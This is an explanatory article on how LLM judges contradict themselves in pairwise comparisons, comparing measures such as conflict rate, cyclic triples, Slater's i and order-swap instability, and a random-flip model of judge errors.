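# How often AI judges contradict themselves: measuring conflict between an LLM judge's comparisons

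## How an AI judge's verdicts can contradict each other

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses answers to a prompt in place of a human rater. It usually reads the prompt and two answers, then returns a verdict that the first is better, the second is better, or the two tie. Developers use LLM judges mainly because people are slow. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), twenty graduate-level researchers compared pairs of answers, taking about seven minutes per easy pair and ten per hard one.

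An AI judge's verdicts can contradict each other. For example, the judge may rate answer A above B, B above C, and C above A, in which case no ranking of the three answers matches all of its verdicts. Researchers count such contradictions in several ways and disagree about what the counts mean.

### What the verdicts are for

To rank several models, a developer can give them the same prompts, have an AI judge compare their answers in pairs, and compute a ranking from the wins. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the judge compares each candidate model with six reference models, from weak to strong, on 455 open-ended prompts. The company then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each model a strength and calculates the chance that one beats another from the difference between their strengths. The judge's verdicts predicted that the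 company's own model would beat a rival 56.5% of the time, and human raters' comparisons gave a win rate of 56.3%.

Contradictions can affect the order of models in such a table. The benchmark AlpacaEval, for example, compares each model with a baseline model. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) cites a finding that the judge's preferences there are circular enough that the order of the models depends on which baseline is used.

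The other use is training. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding its better outputs. A program can't check whether advice is good the way it can check a sum, so developers let a judge supply the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, call pairwise comparison the de facto standard for RLAIF and name Kimi K2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among the models trained that way.

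A judge could also score each answer separately, say from 1 to 10. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reviews literature that finds pairwise comparison tends to be more stable and closer to human judgment. Reflection AI tried both methods in training and found that separate scores bunched together in only about a quarter of the available range. But comparing pairs can produce verdicts that contradict each other.

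### One training step

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) includes one complete set of verdicts from a training run at Microsoft Research. The model being trained, called the policy, produces a group of G different answers to a prompt. In this example G is 4, and the prompt is a user's request for a summary of recent research on sound-wave therapy. The four answers are a refusal, a general summary, a list of some frequency bands, and a report of what was in a research file the policy opened.

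The judge compares every answer with every other. A group of G answers has G(G−1)/2 pairs, so four answers require 6 comparisons and eight require 28. Each answer earns 1 point for a win, half a point for a tie and nothing for a loss.

| Answer | Beats | Ties with | Loses to | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusal | 2, 3 | none | 4 | 2 | +0.63 |
| 2. General summary | none | 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | −0.63 |
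| 3. List of frequency bands | none | 2 | 1, 4 | 0.5 | −1.26 |
| 4. Report from the file | 1, 3 | 2 | none | 2.5 | +1.26 |

The last column comes from group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the method that turns rewards into a change in the policy. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward a prompt should bring. GRPO uses the group itself as the yardstick. As *Range-GRPO* (2026) sets out, it takes each reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

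advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In the example, the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.79. The table leaves out the reward for correct formatting and the penalty for length that Agarwal and colleagues also use. The update then makes every token, or word fragment, of answers 1 and 4 more likely and every token of answers 2 and 3 less likely. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model help prevent abrupt changes to the policy. Training then continues with the next prompts.

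Some developers divide the points by the number of opponents and use the resulting win rate as the reward, as one of the baselines in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) does. Because GRPO standardises the rewards, this gives the same advantages as using the points themselves.

GRPO scores each answer only relative to the others in its group, so contradictory verdicts directly affect the update. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in a group of three, each answer has one win and all three advantages are zero. The policy learns nothing from the group, even though the judge named a clear winner in every comparison.

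Reflection AI has its judge compare each of the policy's answers only with one fixed answer from another model, rather than comparing all pairs. This takes much less computation, but it also hides circular verdicts, because comparisons that all share one opponent cannot form a loop, however erratic the judge is.

### Contradictions on a single pair

The smallest contradiction needs only two answers. The judge picks A over B, someone asks again, and it picks B over A.

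There are two ways to repeat a comparison. A rerun leaves the question unchanged. The verdict may still differ, because language models normally draw each token at random from a set of weighted options. An order swap presents the same two answers in the opposite order. This can change the verdict because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first (or second), a tendency known as position bias. In one of their training runs, Agarwal and colleagues found that the judge preferred the first answer in about 60% of comparisons.

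Developers handle position bias in different ways, and the choice affects which contradictions they can see. Agarwal and colleagues ask about each pair once, in random order, so no answer gains on average, but the bias remains as noise in the rewards. Reflection AI puts the policy's answer in the same position for the whole group, so the bias should raise or lower all the rewards together and drop out when GRPO subtracts the average. In their baseline for *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) follow a third common practice of asking in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts differ, which hides any contradiction on that pair.

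If a judge's verdict flips when the two answers are swapped, the cause could be position bias or randomness, since the judge might also have flipped on a rerun in the same order. Feng and colleagues accept this and use a measure that covers both. Separating them also requires running the same order several times.

### Contradictions across three or more answers

A judge can give the same verdict every time it compares a given pair of answers and still contradict itself across a group. For example, it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To find such contradictions, researchers draw a preference graph for each prompt, with a point for each answer and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. A closed loop of arrows is called a cycle, and three answers that form one are a cyclic triple. The conflict rate is the share of prompts whose graph contains at least one cycle. Liu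 and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 as the Conflict Detection Rate, then renamed it the Cycle Incidence Rate in a later version of the paper, which reports cycles on roughly 5 to 9% of prompts.

Ties make conflicts harder to count. In the graphs of Liu and colleagues, a tie adds no arrow. The sound-therapy example then has four arrows (from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3, from 4 to 1 and from 4 to 3) and no loop, so that prompt would count as free of conflict in the conflict rate. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that the verdicts are inconsistent. Answer 4 beats answer 1 and answer 1 beats answer 2, yet 2 and 4 tie. The same table has a second contradiction, because answer 2 ties with both 3 and 4, which should make 3 and 4 equal, but 4 beats 3.

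Wang and colleagues count both of these patterns as violations, along with true cycles. Two of the four possible triples in the example are contradictory under their definition, but none are under the definition Liu and colleagues use. Contradiction rates can therefore differ widely between two studies even when the judges behave alike.

### Contradictions between formats

A judge's verdicts can also contradict each other when the form of the question changes. For example, a judge may give answer A four points out of five and answer B three when it scores them separately, but pick B when it compares the two directly.

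Wang and colleagues attribute most of the conflict between scores and comparisons to the coarseness of the scale. Two answers of different quality may both receive a 4, and the difference only shows when the judge sees them side by side. They therefore also count it as an inconsistency when a judge gives two answers equal scores but then picks a clear winner. At least one developer trains its judge to avoid such conflicts. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) produces two scores and a ranking at once, and loses half a point of reward if they disagree. This penalty is small compared with the four points the judge earns for a correct ranking.

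### Why anyone counts them

Checking whether a judge is right takes an answer key, usually human labels. These are expensive, and people disagree with each other. Feng and colleagues cite agreement of 66% and 63% in two well-known sets of human comparisons. Finding contradictions takes only the judge's own verdicts, and a developer can collect as many of those as the computing budget allows. Liu and colleagues recommend their rate partly for this reason.

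*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the idea to the statisticians Kendall and Smith, who, long before language models, counted circular triads to test how reliable human judges were in paired-comparison experiments. If the answers have a true order, at least one verdict in every cycle must be wrong, so errors can be detected even when nobody knows that order.

The count doesn't identify which verdict is wrong, and the absence of cycles doesn't show that a judge is accurate. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, and its verdicts would stay the same when the answers were swapped or the comparison was rerun, but it would be wrong on every prompt where the shorter answer was better.

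### What a contradiction might mean

The argument about true order depends on an assumption, and much of the disagreement among researchers starts with that assumption. They have offered four explanations for the contradictions, and each requires a different kind of measurement.

One view is that a contradiction is a failure of logic. The first version of the paper by Liu and colleagues described cycles as logical inconsistencies and urged developers to consider consistency as well as accuracy when choosing a judge. Feng and colleagues take a similar view, suspecting that an inconsistent judge has no settled standard for the question and changes its criteria from pair to pair. If so, a lower contradiction rate indicates a better judge.

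The later version of the Liu paper attributes the same cycles to random measurement error, which can change a verdict when the same comparison is repeated. If so, a single pass over the prompts is a poor measure of the judge's consistency. It is more useful to estimate the chance that any one verdict flips, which requires either reruns or a model of how flips produce cycles.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that most contradictions occur when answers are nearly equal in quality. Even a well-calibrated judge chooses between such answers almost at random, and a flipped verdict does little harm to the final ranking. The raw contradiction rate therefore depends as much on the answers as on the judge. The same judge would have a higher rate on six answers from one model than on six from models of very different ability, so a fair comparison of judges has to hold the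 gap in quality fixed.

Finally, some cycles may be real preferences. If one answer is more accurate, another clearer and a third more complete, a judge that weighs all three qualities can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first without making a mistake. In such cases, the answers have no single true order. Liu and colleagues concede that this happens, and that a method for deleting cycles would then discard valid verdicts.

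Having the judge compare the same answers again can help identify what caused a cycle. A cycle produced by chance should disappear or show up among different answers, and one that depends on a close call should be nearly as unstable. A cycle that keeps returning, whichever answer is shown first, needs another explanation. It could reflect a real preference or a consistent flaw in the judge's reasoning, and repetition alone cannot show which.

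## The view that contradictions are failures of logic, and the measures it uses

Researchers who regard contradictions as failures of logic hold that a competent judge's verdicts on a set of answers should fit some ranking, perhaps with ties. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C must therefore also prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. These researchers consider every violation a defect in the judge, however well its verdicts match human labels.

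Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, treat transitivity as one of three requirements for a dependable language model. (They are not the Alibaba team that introduced the conflict rate.) They borrow a distinction from psychology, where a good test must be both valid (it measures the right thing) and reliable (it gives steady results). Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels checks its validity, and comparing the verdicts with each other checks its reliability.

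Feng and colleagues take the requirement from rational choice theory, where it has a long history. In *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995) call transitivity perhaps the most fundamental notion in decision theory, and say that people often violate it when they compare options in pairs. They developed their method while working on treatment decisions for patients with cancer of the larynx, where no treatment is best if the preferences among them form a loop.

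Developers have a similar practical reason to want transitive judges. A program that compares every pair among 100 answers needs 4,950 verdicts. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, needs fewer than 600 because it infers the rest. If A beat B and B beat C, it ranks A above C without comparing them. When the judge's verdicts contain loops, those inferences can be wrong, and the final ranking can depend on which pairs the program compared.

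Liu, Guo and colleagues tested this argument with five models that sorted summaries by coherence. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with human raters slightly more often than Phi-3-mini, but Phi-3-mini was more transitive, and its ranking correlated slightly better with the human one (0.339 against 0.335). This supports the argument only weakly, because the difference in correlation is tiny and Mistral-7B, the second most transitive of the five, produced the worst ranking, with a correlation of 0.277.

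### The conflict rate

Suppose a judge compares four answers. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it prefers all three to D. This set of verdicts, called "the loop" below, is the test case for each measure.

The conflict rate classes each prompt as either conflicted or not. Liu and colleagues draw the prompt's preference graph, leaving out ties, and look for strongly connected components, which are sets of answers in which each answer can reach every other by following arrows. The prompt counts as conflicted if any component has more than one answer. Because two answers never have arrows in both directions, such a component must contain a cycle of at least three answers.

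They find the components with a method that Robert Tarjan published in 1972. The program follows arrows from answer to answer, numbers each one on arrival and puts it on a pile. In the loop, it goes from A (number 1) to B (2) to C (3). C has an arrow back to A, which is still on the pile, so the program records that C can reach number 1. C also has an arrow to D (4). D has no outgoing arrows, so the program takes it off the pile as a component of one. It then backs up through B to A, recording that B can also reach number 1. A cannot reach anything earlier than itself, so the program removes the rest of the pile (A, B and C) as one component. That component has three members, so the prompt is conflicted.

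Checking every set of three answers for a cycle would be simpler, and it would work just as well when there are no ties, because any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If A also beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle. If C beats A instead, then A, B and C do. But if A ties with C and B ties with D, no three answers form a cycle, though all four still do. Liu, Guo and colleagues draw a similar case to show what a search of triples can miss.

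The yes-or-no result also doesn't show how much the judge contradicts itself. Suppose its comparisons of four answers all fit the ranking A, B, C, D, except that D beats A. This case, which we call "the upset", contains two cyclic triples (A, B, D and A, C, D), while the loop contains only one, but each case counts as one conflicted prompt.

### Cyclic triples and the coefficient of consistency

The count of circular triads, or cyclic triples, that Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published in 1940 tells such cases apart. They compared the count with the largest number possible. *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency*, a manual page for statistical software from the University of Tübingen, gives the formula:

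coefficient of consistency = 1 − T / T_max

Here T is the number of cyclic triples among n answers. T_max, the largest possible T, is n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even and n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a set of verdicts with T_max cyclic triples scores 0.

When there are no ties, T can be computed quickly from the number of wins each answer has. In any three answers that don't form a cycle, exactly one beats both of the others. An answer with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so summing this over all answers gives the number of non-cyclic triples. In the loop, A, B and C have two wins each and D has none, which makes three non-cyclic triples. Four answers contain four triples, so one is cyclic. T_max for four answers is 2, so the coefficient is 0.5. In the upset, the wins are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so two triples are cyclic and the coefficient is 0.

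With four answers, a coefficient of 0.5 is what a judge would average by tossing a coin for every verdict, and 0 is worse than chance. As Maas and colleagues explain, three comparisons among three objects have eight possible outcomes, two of them circular, so a coin-tossing judge would make a quarter of its triples cyclic on average. Four answers contain four triples, so an average of one would be cyclic, for an average coefficient of 0.5, the same as the loop's.

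The manual page also reproduces an example from the 1940 paper, in which a dog chose between six foods, two at a time. Five of the 20 triples were circular, and the most possible was eight, so the coefficient was 0.375. Choosing by coin toss would also have produced five circular triples on average, so the count gives no evidence that the dog had any order of preference.

The choices look more orderly than that. The dog took meat over biscuit, chocolate, pear and cheese, and it took each of those four over apple. But it took apple over meat, and four of the five circular triads include that choice.

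### Slater's *i*

In 1961, Slater introduced a different measure, the smallest number of verdicts that must be reversed to get a perfect ranking. Maas and colleagues describe the procedure and call this number Slater's *i*. The rankings that need only *i* reversals are called the nearest adjoining orders.

For the dog, *i* is 2, even though its choices were no more consistent than chance by Kendall and Babington Smith's count. Reversing the choice of apple over meat removes four of the circular triads, and one more reversal removes the last one, among biscuit, pear and cheese. The other 13 of the dog's 15 choices fit a ranking with meat at the top and apple at the bottom.

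The measures differ because the triple count gives more weight to verdicts that clash badly with the rest, while Slater's *i* gives every reversal the same weight. Reversing one verdict in a perfect ranking, between answers d places apart, creates d − 1 cyclic triples. A reversal between first and last place out of six therefore creates four. A reversal between neighbours creates none, because the result is another ranking.

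Slater's *i* is 1 for both the loop and the upset, so it doesn't distinguish them either, but their nearest rankings differ. Reversing any one of the three verdicts in the loop repairs it, and each choice puts a different answer first. The only single reversal that repairs the upset is that of the verdict that D beats A, which gives the ranking A, B, C, D. A developer who needs to know the best answer would therefore be better off with the upset, even though its coefficient of consistency is 0.

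With four answers, *i* is never more than 1, so its average over many prompts equals the conflict rate, at least when there are no ties. The measure adds information only in larger groups, where it is also harder to compute. A program can try all 24 rankings of four answers, or all 40,320 rankings of eight, but no known method is fast for large sets. Liu and colleagues, who want to delete the verdicts that cause cycles during training, use a quick approximation instead.

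If the answers have a true order, Slater's *i* is also the smallest number of verdicts that could be wrong, though the actual number may be much higher.

### Transitivity, commutativity and negation invariance

Liu, Guo and colleagues use three scores, each running from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

Their transitivity score, s_tran(K), is the share of randomly drawn sets of K answers that contain no cycle. For large collections, they draw up to 1,000 sets. In the loop, three of the four triples contain no cycle, so s_tran(3) is 0.75. The full set of four contains a cycle, so s_tran(4) is 0. For the upset, s_tran(3) is 0.5 and s_tran(4) is 0.

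When K equals the group size, the conflict rate is 1 minus the average score. Choosing K separately lets a researcher compare groups of different sizes, for example by drawing sets of five from both a group of eight and a group of 20.

A transitivity score should be compared with the score a judge would get by tossing coins, which is about 0.12 on s_tran(5). Five answers have ten pairs, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of verdicts, and 120 of them are consistent with a ranking. K items have K(K − 1)/2 pairs and allow 2^(K(K − 1)/2) combinations, not the 2^K that Liu, Guo and colleagues give.

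The commutativity score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner after the two answers swap order. The negation invariance score measures how often the judge picks the other answer when the researchers ask which is worse instead of which is better. For this score, they ask about each pair in both orders, so four answers give 12 tests.

The commutativity and negation invariance scores are independent of transitivity. A judge that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever option came first and under either wording, would score 1 on both.

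A judge can also produce no cycles and still have a commutativity score of 0. If it always picked the first answer it saw, and the program showed every pair in list order, its verdicts would copy the list and so contain no cycles. This is one reason to be wary of a low conflict rate when nobody has checked whether order affects the verdicts.

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested ten models, which are now several generations old, and found that a model's scores on different measures often diverged. When judging the coherence of summaries, Mistral-7B scored 0.95 for transitivity on sets of five, but only 0.60 for commutativity and 0.51 for negation invariance. DeepSeek's chat model had a similar transitivity score (0.93) but scored much higher on commutativity (0.73) and negation invariance (0.85).

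They also found that asking the models to reason in writing before each verdict made them less transitive on this task in all ten cases. Gemma-2-9B's transitivity fell from 0.95 to 0.74, and Llama-2-7B's from 0.88 to 0.43. The researchers suspect that the models applied different standards to different pairs when they reasoned in writing. Random variation in the reasoning could have had the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

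If contradictions are defects, one remedy is to train models to avoid them. Liu, Guo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in a set of human comparisons to imitate noisy data. They then ranked the answers by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and replaced the labels with the verdicts that the ranking implied. A Llama 3 model trained on the noisy labels scored 0.919 on s_tran(5), and one trained on the repaired labels scored 0.954. Agreement with human raters was nearly the same, at 70.3% for the first model and 70.1% for the second.

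### The Non-Transitivity Ratio

The measures described so far either ignore ties or assume there aren't any. The Non-Transitivity Ratio of Wang and colleagues includes them. It is the share of sets of k answers that contain at least one violation. A violation is either a cycle or one of the two contradictions involving ties from the sound-therapy example (x beats y and y beats z but x only ties with z, or x ties with y and y ties with z but x and z don't tie).

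For sets of three, the ratio is 25% in the loop and 50% in the upset, in each case the same as the share of cyclic triples. In the tied ring it is 100%, because A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C, and the other three triples contain the same kind of contradiction.

Wang and colleagues report the ratio for sets of four and five, because they found that sets of three did too little to separate the judges. The figures below are for their baseline, which records a tie when an order swap changes the verdict:

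| Judge | Sets of four with a violation | Sets of five with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 54.7% |

Most of these violations involve ties, partly because of the procedure. A judge with a strong position bias will produce many ties, and some of those ties will conflict with its other verdicts. The ratio counts these conflicts as failures of transitivity, although the underlying problem is the judge's sensitivity to presentation order.

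The highest violation rate in the study, 44.6% of sets of four, came from a version of the 8B model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. This was more than twice the rate of the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics had damaged the model's ability to judge.

### Intra-Pair Instability and Weak Total Order Violation

Feng and colleagues also ask about each pair in both orders, but they keep both verdicts instead of merging them into a tie. They compute two scores from these verdicts.

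Intra-Pair Instability is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagree. It is roughly the reverse of the commutativity score, but it allows ties. Weak Total Order Violation is the smallest number of verdicts that must change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. It extends Slater's *i* to cover ties and both orders.

If the judge gives the same verdicts in both orders, the loop has an instability of 0. Its violation score is 2, because repairing it means reversing both recorded verdicts for one pair. The upset scores the same. The tied ring scores 4, because no change to a single pair can repair it.

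Feng and colleagues describe instability as a local measure and order violation as a global one. In practice the two overlap heavily. A ranking implies the same winner in both orders, so every pair on which the judge disagrees with itself needs at least one change. With six answers there are 15 pairs, so the violation score can't be lower than 15 times the instability. The next table applies this to their harder set of questions, where one model wrote all six answers:

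| Judge | Instability | Changes required by order swaps alone | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.250 | 3.75 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.436 | 6.54 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.460 | 6.90 | 7.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.573 | 8.60 | 8.87 |
| Human annotators | 0.332 | 4.98 | 6.52 |

For all thirteen models that Feng and colleagues tested, order swaps account for at least 89% of the violation score. On the easier questions, where six different models wrote the answers, the share is at least 94%. A high violation score is therefore mostly evidence that verdicts change when the judge sees the same pair in the other order, and only weak evidence of how often the judge's preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A). The rest of the score understates the number of cycles, because a pair with one verdict each way can fit into a ranking in either direction without raising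 the score further.

The human annotators had the largest remainder, about a quarter of their score. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators, so the human figures also reflect disagreement between people. The human test also covered only a sample of 50 questions. The result therefore doesn't show that individual people are less logical than the models.

The same researchers provide the best evidence that some contradictions come from a faulty method of judging. They suspected that the judge's criteria shift from one comparison to the next, which they call situational preference. To test this, they had the judge write one list of criteria for each question and use it for every pair of answers. Instability fell by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%, so shifting criteria seem to be part of the problem, but most of the inconsistency remained.

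Other remedies had mixed results. A 7B judge from the M-Prometheus family, trained specifically for evaluation, was 35% less unstable than its base model, but a 3B judge from another family was 10% more unstable than its own base model. More reasoning helped OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, unlike the older models that Liu, Guo and colleagues tested. Having several copies of a small model debate each pair raised its instability on the easier questions from 0.129 to 0.334.

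### One example, every measure

The table below compares the results for the three sets of verdicts, assuming the judge gives the same verdicts in both orders. The transitivity scores and the conflict rate both leave out ties.

| Measure | Loop: A, B and C form a cycle, and all beat D | Upset: A, B, C, D in order, but D beats A | Tied ring: a cycle of four, with two ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted prompt | yes | yes | yes |
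| Cyclic triples | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Coefficient of consistency | 0.5 | 0 | not defined |
| Slater's *i* | 1 | 1 | not defined |
| s_tran(3) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| s_tran(4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-Transitivity Ratio, sets of three | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Intra-Pair Instability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak Total Order Violation | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The tied ring has the best possible score on one measure and the worst possible on another, so a claim that one judge is more consistent than another means little unless the reader knows which measure it is based on.

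None of these measures records where in the ranking a cycle falls. If D beat A, B and C instead of losing to them, every measure would have the same value. But D would then be the judge's clear winner, and a developer who only wanted the best answer could ignore the cycle below D.

### Published conflict rates

Liu and colleagues measured conflict rates on RewardBench 2, a test set in which each prompt has a group of four answers, one labeled best and three rejected. GPT-5.2 had cycles on 5.0% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.2%. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models.

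Comparing every pair among four answers takes six comparisons, which have 64 possible combinations of results if ties aren't allowed. Only 24 of these are consistent with a ranking, so a judge that chose at random would have a conflict rate of 62.5%. The published rates are far below that.

The later version of the paper gives two different maximum rates. Its summary gives the 5–9% range, which fits the figure for DeepSeek-V3.2, but a later passage puts the maximum at 6.7%. The lower figure is probably left over from the first version, which tested an older set of judges. It also matches the rate for Qwen3-32B with the instructions the researchers used in most of their training runs.

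Qwen3-32B had conflict rates of 6.7%, 6.3%, 5.7% and 2.3% under four different sets of instructions. The lowest rate came from a prompt that told the judge to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt, and ties add no arrows. The spread between these rates is wider than the gap between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so a ranking of judges by conflict rate only holds for the set of instructions used to produce it.

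In RewardBench 2, three of the four answers to each prompt are rejected ones, so a judge can prefer the correct answer over all three and still produce a cycle among them. The conflict rate doesn't distinguish these prompts from ones where the cycle makes it impossible to choose a winner.

### Which measure answers which question

A developer can use the conflict rate to find out how many prompts are affected. It is easy to compute and explain, and it detects long cycles that a search of triples would miss when there are ties.

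Counting the cyclic triples is a better way to find out how badly a prompt is affected. The coefficient of consistency puts that count on a common scale, but it should appear next to the value that coin tosses would give. If the judge often declares ties, the Non-Transitivity Ratio for sets of three is more suitable.

Slater's *i* measures how far a set of verdicts is from a ranking, and it becomes useful once groups have more than four answers. Weak Total Order Violation measures the same thing for a judge that sees each pair in both orders. Order swaps account for much of that score, so it needs to be read alongside Intra-Pair Instability.

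All of these measures count a slight preference the same as a confident one. A cycle among three answers that the judge could hardly tell apart adds as much to the total as a cycle of three confident preferences.

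## The view that contradictions are random measurement error

On this view, an AI judge has a fixed preference between any two answers, but each verdict has some chance of being reversed, much as a cheap scale gives slightly different readings for the same bag of flour. A cycle appears when a reversed verdict conflicts with the judge's other verdicts.

The later version of *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the conflict rate, takes this view. It calls cycles the "topological signature of random measurement errors" and treats the rate as a measure of how steady the judge is. If contradictions come from noise rather than bad reasoning, a developer can ask the judge again or find and discard the stray verdicts instead of getting a better judge.

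The model behind the new version has one main quantity, p, the chance that a verdict reflects the judge's settled opinion. The flip probability, q = 1 − p, is the chance of a random reversal. Liu and colleagues stress that p differs from accuracy. A judge that always picks the longer answer, for example, has a p of 1, however often it is wrong. An "error" in this model is therefore a departure from the judge's own ranking, which may itself be mistaken.

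The later version offers one experimental argument for the change of view. When a cycle came up in training, one program deleted a randomly chosen arrow and another reversed it. Reversing gave a slightly worse model (51.0 against 51.6 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts for comparing models). Liu and colleagues conclude that cycles come from uncertainty rather than from confident but reversed judgments. This is weak evidence, because the gap is smaller than the spread between repeated training runs, and a program that picks one arrow of three at random will usually reverse a sound verdict, whatever caused the cycle.

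### Why a wrong verdict joins more cycles

The theoretical argument is better. Suppose a judge has a settled order from answer 1 (the best) to answer 8 (the worst), and each verdict independently matches that order with probability p = 0.9. Suppose also that its verdict on 1 and 8 is reversed. Take any answer in between, such as 4. If the judge correctly prefers 1 to 4 and 4 to 8, the three verdicts form a loop, or cyclic triple: 8 beats 1, 1 beats 4 and 4 beats 8. Both correct verdicts occur with probability p², or 0.81. Six answers lie between 1 and 8, so the reversed verdict is part of 6 × 0.81 = 4.86 cyclic triples on average.

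A correct arrow can be in a cycle only if another arrow in that cycle is wrong. For each possible third answer, the chance of this is at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9, so a correct arrow is in at most 0.54 cyclic triples on average. The wrong arrow is in at least nine times as many. In general, the ratio for such an error is about p/(1 − p), which is 4 when p is 0.8 and 1.5 when p is 0.6. Deleting the arrows that are in the most cycles should therefore mostly delete errors.

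The ratio only holds for errors that span most of the ranking. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but incorrectly add that a wrong arrow is part of more cycles than a right one at any distance. Suppose the judge puts answers 4 and 5 in the wrong order. No answer lies between them, so every possible cycle runs through an answer ranked above or below both. The wrong arrow is part of 0.54 of these cycles on average, exactly as many as the right arrow would be. Counting cycles therefore can't show which verdicts on neighbouring answers are wrong.

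### Finding the errors in simulated verdicts

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on simulated judges. They gave groups of 8 to 12 answers a random true order, then flipped each verdict with a fixed probability between 10% and 30%. A program ranked the answers by their wins and losses and removed the verdicts that contradicted the ranking. The researchers then checked how many of the removed verdicts had been flipped. They ran 1,000 trials for each of 25 combinations of group size and flip probability.

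| Flip probability | Groups with a cycle | Removed arrows that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
| 15% | 98.7% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 99.7% | 85.7% |
| 25% | 99.9% | 83.7% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 79.1% |

Overall, 85.2% of the removed arrows were errors. Picking arrows at random would have found errors 20.1% of the time. The share of removed arrows that were errors rose with group size, from 76.3% with 8 answers to 91.6% with 12.

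The simulation shows that the method finds random errors when all the errors are random. It can't show that random errors cause a real judge's cycles, because the researchers built that cause into the simulation. The simulated conditions also differ greatly from those in the tests of real judges. Nearly every simulated group contains a cycle, while the real judges, tested on groups of four, produced cycles on 5 to 9% of prompts.

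A short calculation, which is not in the paper, estimates how many of the removed arrows would be errors in groups of four when errors are rare. Three different single flips can each cause a cycle. If the last answer beats the first, this is the upset from the previous section, and only one reversal repairs it, so the program finds the error. If the third beats the first, or the fourth beats the second, the result is a loop of three answers in which all three arrows look alike, so any method has a one-in-three chance of removing the right one. On average, (1 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3, or 56%, of the removed arrows would be errors. When only 2 or 3% of verdicts are wrong, this is far better than picking at random, but nearly half the deleted verdicts would be sound. Liu and colleagues report 50–70% "in practice", well below their simulation's average.

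They also say their argument holds only if the judge is right more often than not, the answers have a true order, and most cycles come from random error. Groups should have at least four answers, preferably eight or more. They acknowledge that real judges make more errors on some prompts and pairs than on others, whereas their model gives every verdict the same independent chance of flipping.

### From flips to a conflict rate

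The model also predicts how many prompts should contain a cycle, so it can be tested against the published rates. The calculations in this part and the next are not from the paper either.

Suppose the judge compares every pair in a group of G answers, without ties. A set of verdicts has no cycle only if it matches some ranking. If that ranking disagrees with the true order on m pairs, the judge produces it by flipping exactly those m verdicts, with probability q^m × p^(G(G−1)/2 − m). Adding this up over all possible rankings gives a compact formula, with r = q/p:

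chance of no cycle = p^(G(G−1)/2) × the product, for k from 1 to G, of (1 − r^k)/(1 − r)

For four answers, this is p⁶(1 + r)(1 + r + r²)(1 + r + r² + r³). The conflict rate is 1 minus the result:

| Flip probability (q) | Conflict rate in groups of four |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 25.4% |
| 20% | 42.9% |
| 50% | 62.5% |

The last row is the coin-tossing rate from the previous section. The formula also agrees fairly well with the simulation. For a flip probability of 10%, it gives an average conflict rate of 95.7% over the five group sizes, compared with 94.7% in the simulation.

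When q is small, there is a simpler version:

conflict rate ≈ q(G − 1)(G − 2)/2

With so few errors, a group rarely contains more than one flip, so the conflict rate is roughly q times the number of pairs whose reversal makes a cycle. Reversing two neighbours in the ranking doesn't make a cycle, so this number is the total number of pairs, G(G − 1)/2, minus the G − 1 pairs of neighbours. For four answers, the conflict rate is about 3q.

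Qwen3-32B's 6.7% conflict rate with the usual instructions implies a flip probability of about 2.3%. The rates for GPT-5.2 (5.0%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (8.2%) imply about 1.7% and 2.9%. If the noise model is right, these judges flip far fewer of their verdicts than the 10 to 30% in the simulation.

### Most mistakes leave no cycle

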